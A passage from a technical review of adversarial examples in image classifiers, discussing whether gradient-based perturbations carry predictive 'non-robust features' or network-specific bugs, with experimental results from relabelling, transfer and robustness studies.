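3. Use PGD to lower the network's loss for the target class, with 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, this budget allows a change of about 0.009 per value, or just over two of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit file.
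4. Give the perturbed image the target class as its new label.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels alone, then test it on unperturbed test images with their true labels.

They ran one version in which each image got a random target and another in which each class's target was the next class in the list. They also ran both versions, with an L2 budget of 3, on "restricted ImageNet", which groups part of the ImageNet photo collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

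| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on restricted ImageNet. Researchers had used the CIFAR-10 test images for years, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested on a newer set, CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and reported 62.0% with random targets but only 33.4% with fixed ones. The fixed-target accuracy was ten points lower than in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, but still more than three times the rate of guessing.

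The fixed-target version is the stricter test because it makes the link between what people see in an image and its new label misleading, whereas random targets only remove that link. With CIFAR-10's usual order of classes, every cat gets the label "deer" and every truck gets "aeroplane". What people see in a training image then predicts its label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would call the cats in the test set deer, and its accuracy would be close to zero. To do well, the network has to learn from the perturbations and give them more weight than the visible objects.

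Ilyas and colleagues measured this preference directly. The network they trained with fixed targets labelled 43.7% of test images correctly and gave 16.2% the shifted label, which it would have learned to give if it had relied on the visible objects. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network. Changes this small seldom alter such a network's predictions, so they should contain little for a new network to learn. The new network labelled 5.8% of test images correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label, because it had learned to recognise the visible objects and attach the wrong labels to them.

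These results are strong evidence against step 3 of the pessimistic argument, if "meaning" includes being predictive. The attacker computed every perturbation from loss gradients, and a network learned from those perturbations to classify new photographs. However, PGD takes 100 gradient steps, each at a slightly different image, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the single gradient at the original photograph. The new network also learned from tens of thousands of perturbations, so any one of them might contain only a faint predictive pattern, along with much that predicts nothing.

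### Faint traces of visible features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment on the work in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) proposed that the new network might be learning robust features that the attack had faintly strengthened. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose a feature equals $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" after the attack are half cats, at 1.1, and half dogs, at $-0.9$, so their average is 0.1. By the same calculation, the images labelled "dog" average $-0.1$. A network could learn from this difference even though the feature is robust.

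Fixed targets prevent this, because every image labelled "dog" is then a cat, with the feature at 0.9, and every image labelled "cat" is a dog, with the feature at $-0.9$. The feature strongly indicates the wrong label, and the attacker's budget is too small to reverse its sign.

Goh measured the leakage using the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could calculate. A linear model given only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target ones. He compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the result for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage explains a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. The share may be larger still, since a deep network could exploit robust features that a linear model can't. The 6.81%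 is below chance, as expected if the robust features misled the model. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with fixed targets.

The fixed-target results also address the problem with mixed features. If the attack had reversed only a useless component, the useful component would still have matched the original class, and training would have paired it with the wrong label. A network that learned the mixture would then have done badly on the test set.

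### Learning from a network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these mislabeled images reached 49.7% on the test set.

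In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read the handwritten digits of MNIST, then had it label pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, so it might label a dress "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace explained these results as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. On this view, the experiments on perturbed images are also distillation, and the perturbations "are not necessary to enable learning".

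Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiments also work when the new network has a different design, so it can't just be recovering the first network's weights and must be learning similar features, as they had proposed. If those features didn't help predict the labels of new images, learning them would not have made the new network accurate. They suggested the same thing happens in Wallace's experiment. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network would learn the same association, which would help on the test set because many frogs do appear against green.

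The reply is convincing about the CIFAR-10 experiments. Wallace chose images that the first network could have mislabeled because of anything visible, such as a green background. In the fixed-target dataset, the label depends only on the original class, so without the perturbations a new network would learn only the shifted names. The network trained on the perturbed images labels 43.7% of test images correctly, and the information that allows this must come from the perturbations.

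Distillation still affects how we interpret the result. Wallace also gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 points their original label. The data had no general pattern, so the adversarial examples must have conveyed the shape of the first network's decision boundary. This suggests that perturbations mainly carry information about the network, and that they predict labels on new photographs when the network has learned to do so. This still counts against the claim that gradients have no meaning, because a perturbation that reveals a network's decision boundary is at least partly faithful to the network.

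Engstrom and colleagues also clarified that they meant fixing the bugs in networks would not be enough to remove adversarial examples. They did not mean that "adversarial examples cannot be bugs", since overfitting and high dimensionality can cause them too. They also did not mean that the dataset is the only cause, since it may contain useful non-robust features that only some network designs can learn.

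### Which networks learn from the perturbations

If two networks rely on similar non-robust features, a perturbation that fools one should often fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-target images, which they had computed from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of each design. The designs that reached higher accuracy after training on the perturbed images were also fooled more often. The relationship also held when they counted a network as fooled only if it chose the attacker's target class.

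Five designs are a small sample, but a result from the opposite case is consistent with them. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks, and new networks could not learn from these examples.

### Trying to remove the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, which was to remove non-robust features from the training images and see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. They started from an adversarially trained network and took the activations of its second-to-last layer, $g(x)$, as the list of features it uses. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to minimise

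$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The resulting image $x_r$ activates the robust network's features in nearly the same way as $x$ and has the same label. Any other pattern in $x_r$ should come from the random starting image and so be unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues called the new images a "robustified" dataset. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the same way from a standard network. Its images look mostly like the random starting images, so people see little connection between the images and their labels.

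| How the network learned | Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, images built from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

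In the main result, shown in the third row, ordinary training on the robustified images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy (about 48%), which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the data. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, did not lower that figure much more. The last row gives further evidence of predictive patterns that people don't recognise, since a network reached 87.68% accuracy after training on images that look mislabelled.

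Later tests make this protection look weaker. In January 2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported a new attempt on CIFAR-10. At an L-infinity budget of 3/255, ordinary training on robustified images gave 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training and 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. At the usual budget of 8/255, ordinary training on robustified images gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

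The new figures don't contradict the old ones, because they come from a larger budget. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 1.74 in Euclidean (L2) length on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the largest L2 budget in the original tests. But the robustified images compare badly with adversarial training, which retained most of its accuracy at a budget where they gave almost no protection. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) had already questioned whether training on such a dataset is a real defence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, likewise found only limited robustness when they used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

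*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers an explanation. It used the network trained on robustified images to construct another dataset by the same procedure. The new images looked mostly like their random starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network. The network had apparently found non-robust features in images that were supposed to lack them. The robustified dataset is therefore poor evidence that researchers can remove the vulnerability by filtering these features out of the data. The result of the relabelling experiment still stands because it does not depend on such filtering.

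### Small parts of visible patterns

It may be impossible to remove the fragile patterns cleanly because some of them are part of the visible ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that a non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the object in the photograph. It might instead respond to a small part of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" very well but is easy for an attacker to imitate or erase. The paper describes features of the second kind as entangled with robust ones.

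To test for entanglement, they trained classifiers on perturbed, relabelled images, so that only non-robust features would help. They then tested the classifiers on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two sets of features had nothing in common, the classifiers could do no better than guess. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with random targets scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images built from networks with various degrees of adversarial training, against 10% for guessing. Training with fixed targets, which controls for leakage, reduced this to between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, the fixed-target classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4%.

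Springer and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 scores with fixed targets, though they look negligible, should be below chance without entanglement, because the classifier has learned to attach the wrong labels to robust features. The later re-test of robustified images weakens this argument, because if those images still contain non-robust features, the classifiers may have relied on those features directly. However, an image that makes a robust network respond as it would to a dog may have to contain the small details of a dog, in which case the leftover features are themselves a sign of entanglement.

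Entanglement would change what follows from step 2, that people see nothing relevant in the perturbation. They might fail to recognise a pattern because it is a fragment of something they would recognise whole, and the fragment is too faint and small to identify by itself.

### How widely the patterns predict

Patterns that predict labels under one training method can be of little use under another. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from images without labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks by each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary images. Across the four methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust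 features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method also seldom worked on networks trained by another.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels and are "not really useful". That is too strong if "useful" means predictive, since the features do predict the labels of new photographs. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly because it correlates with them. But the result suggests that these patterns carry less general information about an image's content than visible features do.

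In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical imaging tasks, which included tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and used an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, of 59.24% on the tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in X-rays (guessing gives 50%). Performance on the other three tasks was also well above guessing. They did not run the fixed-target version, so the kind of leakage Goh measured could account for part of these scores.

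Mouton and colleagues also tested networks on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other corruptions. This reversed the order of standard and adversarially trained networks:

| Task and training | Original test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
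| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On corrupted images, the networks trained only on non-robust features mostly did little better than guessing, except on the pneumonia task. A pattern can therefore predict the label on new images from the same source but lose most of its predictive value when the images are blurred or noisy. The same might happen with images from a different hospital's scanner, though the study used artificial corruptions, small images and only one network design.

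### Fragile patterns in unperturbed photographs

A feature that predicts the label on average will still mislead a network on some images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such images among the 50,000 unperturbed photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained (robust) one. Both were right on 66.14% of the photographs and both wrong on 19.57%. The standard network alone was right on 10.00%, and the robust network alone on 4.28%. Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network got right the Jammed Set, and believe non-robust patterns in them mislead the standard network.

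They then removed fine detail from the photographs with a filter. The standard network's accuracy on the Jammed Set rose from zero to 31.8%. With a stronger filter, its accuracy on the photographs that only it had labelled correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%. We would expect this if fine detail misleads the network in the first group and helps it in the second. But the selection of the photographs guarantees part of the effect. Because the network's accuracy started at zero in the first group and 100% in the second, changing its predictions could only raise its accuracy in the first and lower it in the second. Two standard networks trained from different starting weights would also disagree on some photographs, so some of the Jammed Set may have nothing to do with non-robust features.

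Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail of jammed photographs onto photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they split a jammed photograph into its components and put it back together, the network gave the wrong label again 99.9% of the time. The misleading effect therefore depends on how the fine detail fits the rest of the photograph, and someone who examined the detail alone could not predict what the network does with it.

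Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing was similarly disruptive. In a run that tracked individual photographs, 738 of the 2,140 photographs in the Jammed Set left it and 873 others entered. Zhang and colleagues take the nearly constant total as evidence that the weakness lies in the relation between the network and the data rather than in particular images. The turnover also suggests that many of these photographs were close to a decision boundary, where almost any small alteration can change the prediction.

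## Perturbations that other networks ignore

The relabelling experiment showed that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that predict labels, but not whether an attack needs such patterns to succeed. Nakkiran showed that attacks can succeed without them. He constructed adversarial examples that fool one network, have almost no effect on others, and are useless for training a new network to classify ordinary images. These are adversarial bugs, like the attacks on the useless third coordinate in the Gaussian example.

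### Attacking one network and sparing ten others

Nakkiran expected ordinary PGD to mix real patterns with quirks. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane might make the picture bluer, for example, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and any well-trained network could have learned that association. He wanted changes that affected only the network under attack. He therefore trained an 18-layer network $f$ on CIFAR-10 as the victim, along with ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack is

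$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\Big[\nabla_x\ell_t(x^{k};f)+\tfrac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x\ell_y(x^{k};f_i)\Big]\Big)$$

The gradient of $f$ pushes the image toward the target label $t$, while the averaged gradient keeps the other ten networks confident in the true label $y$.

The three-coordinate classifier shows why this isolates the victim's quirks. Its weights were $(1,100,100)$, and only the first two coordinates carried information about the label. Suppose other classifiers, trained from different starting points, have weights $(1,100,0)$. Decreasing the second coordinate lowers every classifier's score, so the averaged gradient opposes that change. Decreasing the third coordinate by just over 0.11 flips the victim's label but leaves the other classifiers' scores at 11.

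Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained network that was not one of the ten and counted a transfer only if this network also chose the target label.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
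| Nakkiran's attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets and the L-infinity budget. A network trained on ordinary PGD images labelled 23.7% of unperturbed test images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferring images labelled 2.5% correctly and assigned the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible objects.

The fixed-target test could miss a faint predictive pattern, because the visible object in each image points to a different class than the perturbation does. Random targets remove this conflict. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues ran both versions with Nakkiran's attack. Accuracy was 7.8% with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones. Guessing gives 10%, and ordinary PGD images had given 62.0%. If these perturbations contain any predictive pattern, it is very weak.

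The perturbations are therefore faithful to the attacked network, which responds to them almost every time, but they are not predictive. However, Nakkiran obtained them only by using the gradients of ten other networks to cancel part of the attacked network's gradient. When he followed the network's own gradient, more than half of the resulting examples transferred.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They added that the new images fit what Ilyas and colleagues had found across network designs, which is that networks learn less from perturbations that transfer less. They also rejected the idea that PGD only leaks a small amount of predictive information. If it did, they argued, a network trained with fixed targets would rely mainly on the visible objects, but theirs had relied mainly on the perturbations.

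That preference does not hold in all of Nakkiran's tests of ordinary PGD. Under the L-infinity budget, his new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4% against 23.7%). Under the L2 budget, it gave the shifted label less often (27.3% against 33.2%). In both cases, accuracy was far above what visible objects alone would allow, so the predictive patterns were present. But how much a new network relies on them depends on the details of the attack and the training.

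### Vulnerability from wrong labels

Nakkiran also designed a problem whose data contain no fragile features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, either all black (every pixel value is $-1$) or all white ($+1$). He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each value and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A classifier that averages the brightness can tell black from white even if an attacker shifts every value by nearly 0.9.

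He trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The wrong labels explain the difference. A white image labelled "black" differs from the other white images only in its pixel noise, so a network can fit that label only by making its output change steeply in response to tiny differences that are unrelated to the colour of a new image. The steep slopes remain after training, and an attacker can follow them. Engstrom and colleagues called the problem a "neat real-world demonstration" of vulnerability from overfitting. They also pointed out that ordinary networks stay robust on these images without label noise or overfitting, which supports their view that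 the dataset matters.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in two real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of these images' labels. They proved that if the data are concentrated in small single-class clusters, any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly is vulnerable to adversarial examples once the training set is large enough. However, they found that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

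Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They proved that if a classifier fits noisy labels, an attacker can fool it on at least a quarter of inputs, for any data in a bounded region and given enough training examples. The proof shows that each of these inputs has a mislabelled training example nearby, which takes an enormous number of examples in high dimensions. For MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, they estimate that the theorem requires more than $10^{784}$ images, but experiments show a strong effect with 50,000.

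So proximity to mislabelled images can't be the whole explanation, and the way networks generalise must also make them vulnerable on images much further away. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that this happens in linear models with more parameters than training examples. The smallest weights that fit noisy data can predict new cases well and still be easy to fool, even when the true rule is robust. But Paleka and Sanyal found that human labellers' mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones. Experiments with random label noise, such as those on black and white images, may therefore overstate how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from wrong labels.

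### How common adversarial bugs are

Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces them. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and four more in the same way from different random seeds. They averaged the confidences of the four extra networks, which gives $\tilde f$, and measured how much this average changed between an original image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$:

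$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of confidences are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class $y$ and the adversarial class $t$. A score of 1 means the attack changed the four networks' outputs as much as swapping in a real image of class $t$ would. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues count such an example as a bug.

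They scored only the attacks that succeeded on the original network. The table gives results for that network and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which is described below.

| L-infinity budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: successful examples scoring below 0.10 | Sharpness-aware: robust accuracy | Sharpness-aware: successful examples scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
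| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful adversarial examples against the standard network barely affected the other networks at the smallest budget, 1/255, but almost all had a larger effect at 8/255. The exact share depends on the cut-off, and only 23.1% of the examples at 1/255 scored below 0.01. An adversarially trained network showed the same trend at larger budgets, where the share scoring below 0.10 fell from 42.8% at 5/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

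Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks mostly use bugs and that stronger ones switch to predictive features. The three-coordinate classifier shows that the same trend could appear without a switch. Its most efficient attack changes the second and third coordinates equally, and a step of 0.078 flips it. The same step lowers the score of a classifier with weights $(1,100,0)$ only from 11 to 5.5, so that classifier stays more than 99% confident. The metric would count the example as a bug, even though half of the attack's effect came from a predictive coordinate. A step slightly more than twice as long in the same direction would fool the second classifier too.

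A low score therefore means that the perturbation was too weak to change the other networks' outputs, though it may still contain a predictive pattern. The gradient's linear approximation is most accurate for the smallest perturbations, where the share of apparent bugs is highest. But that share is an upper estimate of how many perturbations contain no pattern from the data, which limits what we can conclude about gradients from it.

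A separate test suggests that examples built not to transfer work differently from ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues had trained their network on images that they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured, so it should have learned patterns that survive such changes. They made one set of adversarial examples with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's attack, both with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and applied the same random changes to both sets. The network still gave the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary examples, but it went back to the original image's label for 85.7% of the non-transferring ones.

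We would expect this if the bugs were small, isolated blind spots. But an attack that also has to avoid fooling the other networks may leave its images closer to the decision boundary, where almost any change could restore the original label. Comparing examples that fool the network with equal confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around some of their examples and found that bugs sat in much sharper dips than ordinary adversarial examples did. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss low even after the worst small change $v$ to the weights:

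$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|<\rho}\ \ell_y(x;\,w+v)\Big]$$

The method resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the image. As the table shows, it reduced the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. Fewer attacks also succeeded, so low-scoring examples fell from roughly a fifth of all test images to about a twentieth. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

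Other researchers had suggested that sharpness-aware training makes networks learn more robust features. To check, Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations from the gradients of the extra networks and measured how large these had to be to fool the original one. The average L2 length needed was 0.38 for both standard and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the sharpness-aware network had almost no robust accuracy. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove many quirks without making the shared patterns less fragile.

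### What transfer measures

These estimates assume that if a perturbation fools several networks, it uses a pattern in the data. But the five networks used in the metric had the same design, training images and training procedure. If that procedure reliably produces some quirk, all five will have it, and the metric will count it as a feature of the data.

Comparisons across network designs show that the concern is reasonable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs using ordinary PGD with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then tested the perturbed images on other networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate them to one another.

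| Network tested | Share of successful ResNet-50 attacks that also fooled it |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.9% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 12.2% |
| Seven vision transformers | 1.0% to 8.2% |

DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 both have shortcut connections between layers. Attacks on a vision transformer likewise fooled a smaller transformer 57.6% of the time but ResNet-50 only 10.2% of the time. Transfer thus depends heavily on network design, and a perturbation that fools many convolutional networks might exploit something about convolution.

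The gap between designs may also arise because they rely on different real patterns, and its size depends on the attack. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that attacks designed to transfer work across very different architectures. In tests by Yu and colleagues, an attack that emphasises ResNet-50's shortcut connections raised the fooling rate on one small transformer from 8.2% to 30.3%.

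Training methods can also create shared weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The overlap was near zero for pairs that included a standard network but consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, even those with different designs. Ordinary PGD examples also transferred better between the adversarially trained networks. These shared weaknesses could be a quirk of adversarial training, or they could arise because adversarial training pushes networks toward the same visible parts of the object, which would be a real pattern in the data.

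A perturbation that does not transfer may still contain something predictive. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an experiment with a linear model and a quadratic model trained on the same images of digits. The images contained artificial marks that depended on a combination of pixel values, which only the quadratic model could use. Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. An attack on the marks would exploit a predictive pattern in the data but fail to transfer to the linear model.

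In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues computed single perturbations that made two image classifiers choose two different wrong classes. This worked on over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then made two training sets from the perturbed images, one labelled with the first network's wrong class and the other with the second's, and trained new networks on each. When the original two were 18-layer networks with the same design and starting weights, the new networks classified between 50.1% and 59.2% of ordinary test images correctly. One perturbation can therefore contain predictive patterns for two classes, and networks can differ in which they follow. The wrong classes were chosen at random, so some of this accuracy may come from faint traces of visible features.

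Retraining is a more direct test than transfer, because a quirk shared by many networks could make an attack transfer but could not help a new network label ordinary photographs. However, retraining can give a false negative when the images contain a predictive pattern that the new network fails to learn. Waseda and colleagues attacked an 18-layer ResNet and a VGG16 together, then trained new networks on the resulting images with the labels chosen for VGG16. A new VGG16 reached 71.0% accuracy, while a new ResNet reached 10.2%, no better than guessing.

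### What counts as a feature

Li and colleagues question whether successful retraining is enough to call a pattern a feature. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to all training images of one class. A network trained on those images learns to associate the mark with the class, although the mark has nothing to do with the object. Li and colleagues propose counting a pattern as truly useful only if it helps under several training methods.

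To make this precise, they treat a feature as a filter $g$ that turns one image into another, for instance by keeping only its edges. A network learns from the filtered images by some training method $T$, and $U(g,T)$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to what it has learned. With $U(T)$ as the accuracy of the same method on unfiltered images, the measure of usefulness is

$$\min_T\ \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}$$

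On this measure, non-robust features scored far lower than robust ones on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features kept 64.5% of the usual accuracy when the network trained with labels, but only 14.1% when it learned by removing noise from images. Robust features kept 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively.

These patterns came from a network trained with labels, so Li and colleagues also extracted patterns from networks trained without labels. When the patterns came from a network trained by contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image, a new network trained the same way reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A new network trained on the same patterns with labels reached 18.7%, even though the patterns should have predicted the labels. Each method seems to find fragile patterns that the others largely miss.

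Adversarial examples transferred poorly even between two ResNet-50s trained by different methods, but well between different designs trained with labels, so differences in design don't explain why examples seldom transferred between training methods. Part of the gap comes from how Li and colleagues computed the attacks. Examples that raised the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which moved the network's internal representation of the image away from that of the original, reduced it to 33.2%.

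The backdoor comparison is weaker than it looks, because a backdoor predicts labels only where someone has planted it, while the patterns in CIFAR-10 were not planted and help to classify new photographs from the same source. The measure is also very strict, because it takes the minimum over training methods. Contrastive learning, for example, often uses copies of images with randomly altered colours, which trains the network to ignore colour. Colour could then score poorly, even though people can see it and it helps to tell a frog from a fire engine.

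Nakkiran, by contrast, thinks Ilyas and colleagues define useful, non-robust features too broadly. In his black-and-white problem, a function could return the colour of the image, but return the opposite colour if any pixel value is above 1.1 or below $-1.1$, the limits of the noise. It would be as predictive as the colour itself, because no image in the data crosses those limits. But each image has 3,072 values, and one of them usually lies within about 0.0001 of a limit, so a tiny change reverses the output. The function therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the problem was designed to have none. In response to a related point from Goh, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that finding a more precise definition is an important problem.

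Much of the dispute over whether adversarial examples are "features" or "bugs" therefore depends on how "feature" is defined. If a feature is anything in the data that predicts labels on new images from the same source, ordinary PGD perturbations contain features and Nakkiran's perturbations do not. If a feature must also be useful to networks trained for other purposes, most of the fragile patterns don't qualify, although they still predict the label and the attacked network still relies on them.

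## Gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks

How a gradient looks depends on how the network was trained. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the loss gradients of image classifiers as pictures. The gradients of standard networks looked like static, while those of adversarially trained networks traced structures in the photograph. Researchers now call a gradient perceptually aligned if it looks to people like the relevant object or class. Step 2 of the pessimistic argument, that people see nothing relevant in the gradient, is therefore true of standard networks but not of all neural networks.

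Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so the features it keeps should be closer to the ones people use. They also constructed artificial data on which standard and adversarial training lead to different features. One coordinate equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ coordinates is almost pure noise, with a variance of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

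Suppose $d$ is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $\eta$ is 0.072. Each faint coordinate alone has the same sign as the label only 52.9% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.997% of the time. A classifier that uses the average has a gradient spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, none of which looks informative. An attacker who shifts each coordinate by 0.144 makes this classifier wrong almost every time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first coordinate and stays 95% accurate under any L-infinity budget below 1. Its gradient is easy to read because the classifier ignores the faint coordinates, even though together they predict the label better than the first coordinate does. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on such data has at most 19% robust accuracy.

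Randomised smoothing, like adversarial training, can produce recognisable gradients. It makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) changed images to raise smoothed classifiers' scores for a chosen class, and the resulting images resembled that class. With a standard network, the same procedure usually produces a grainy version of the original image.

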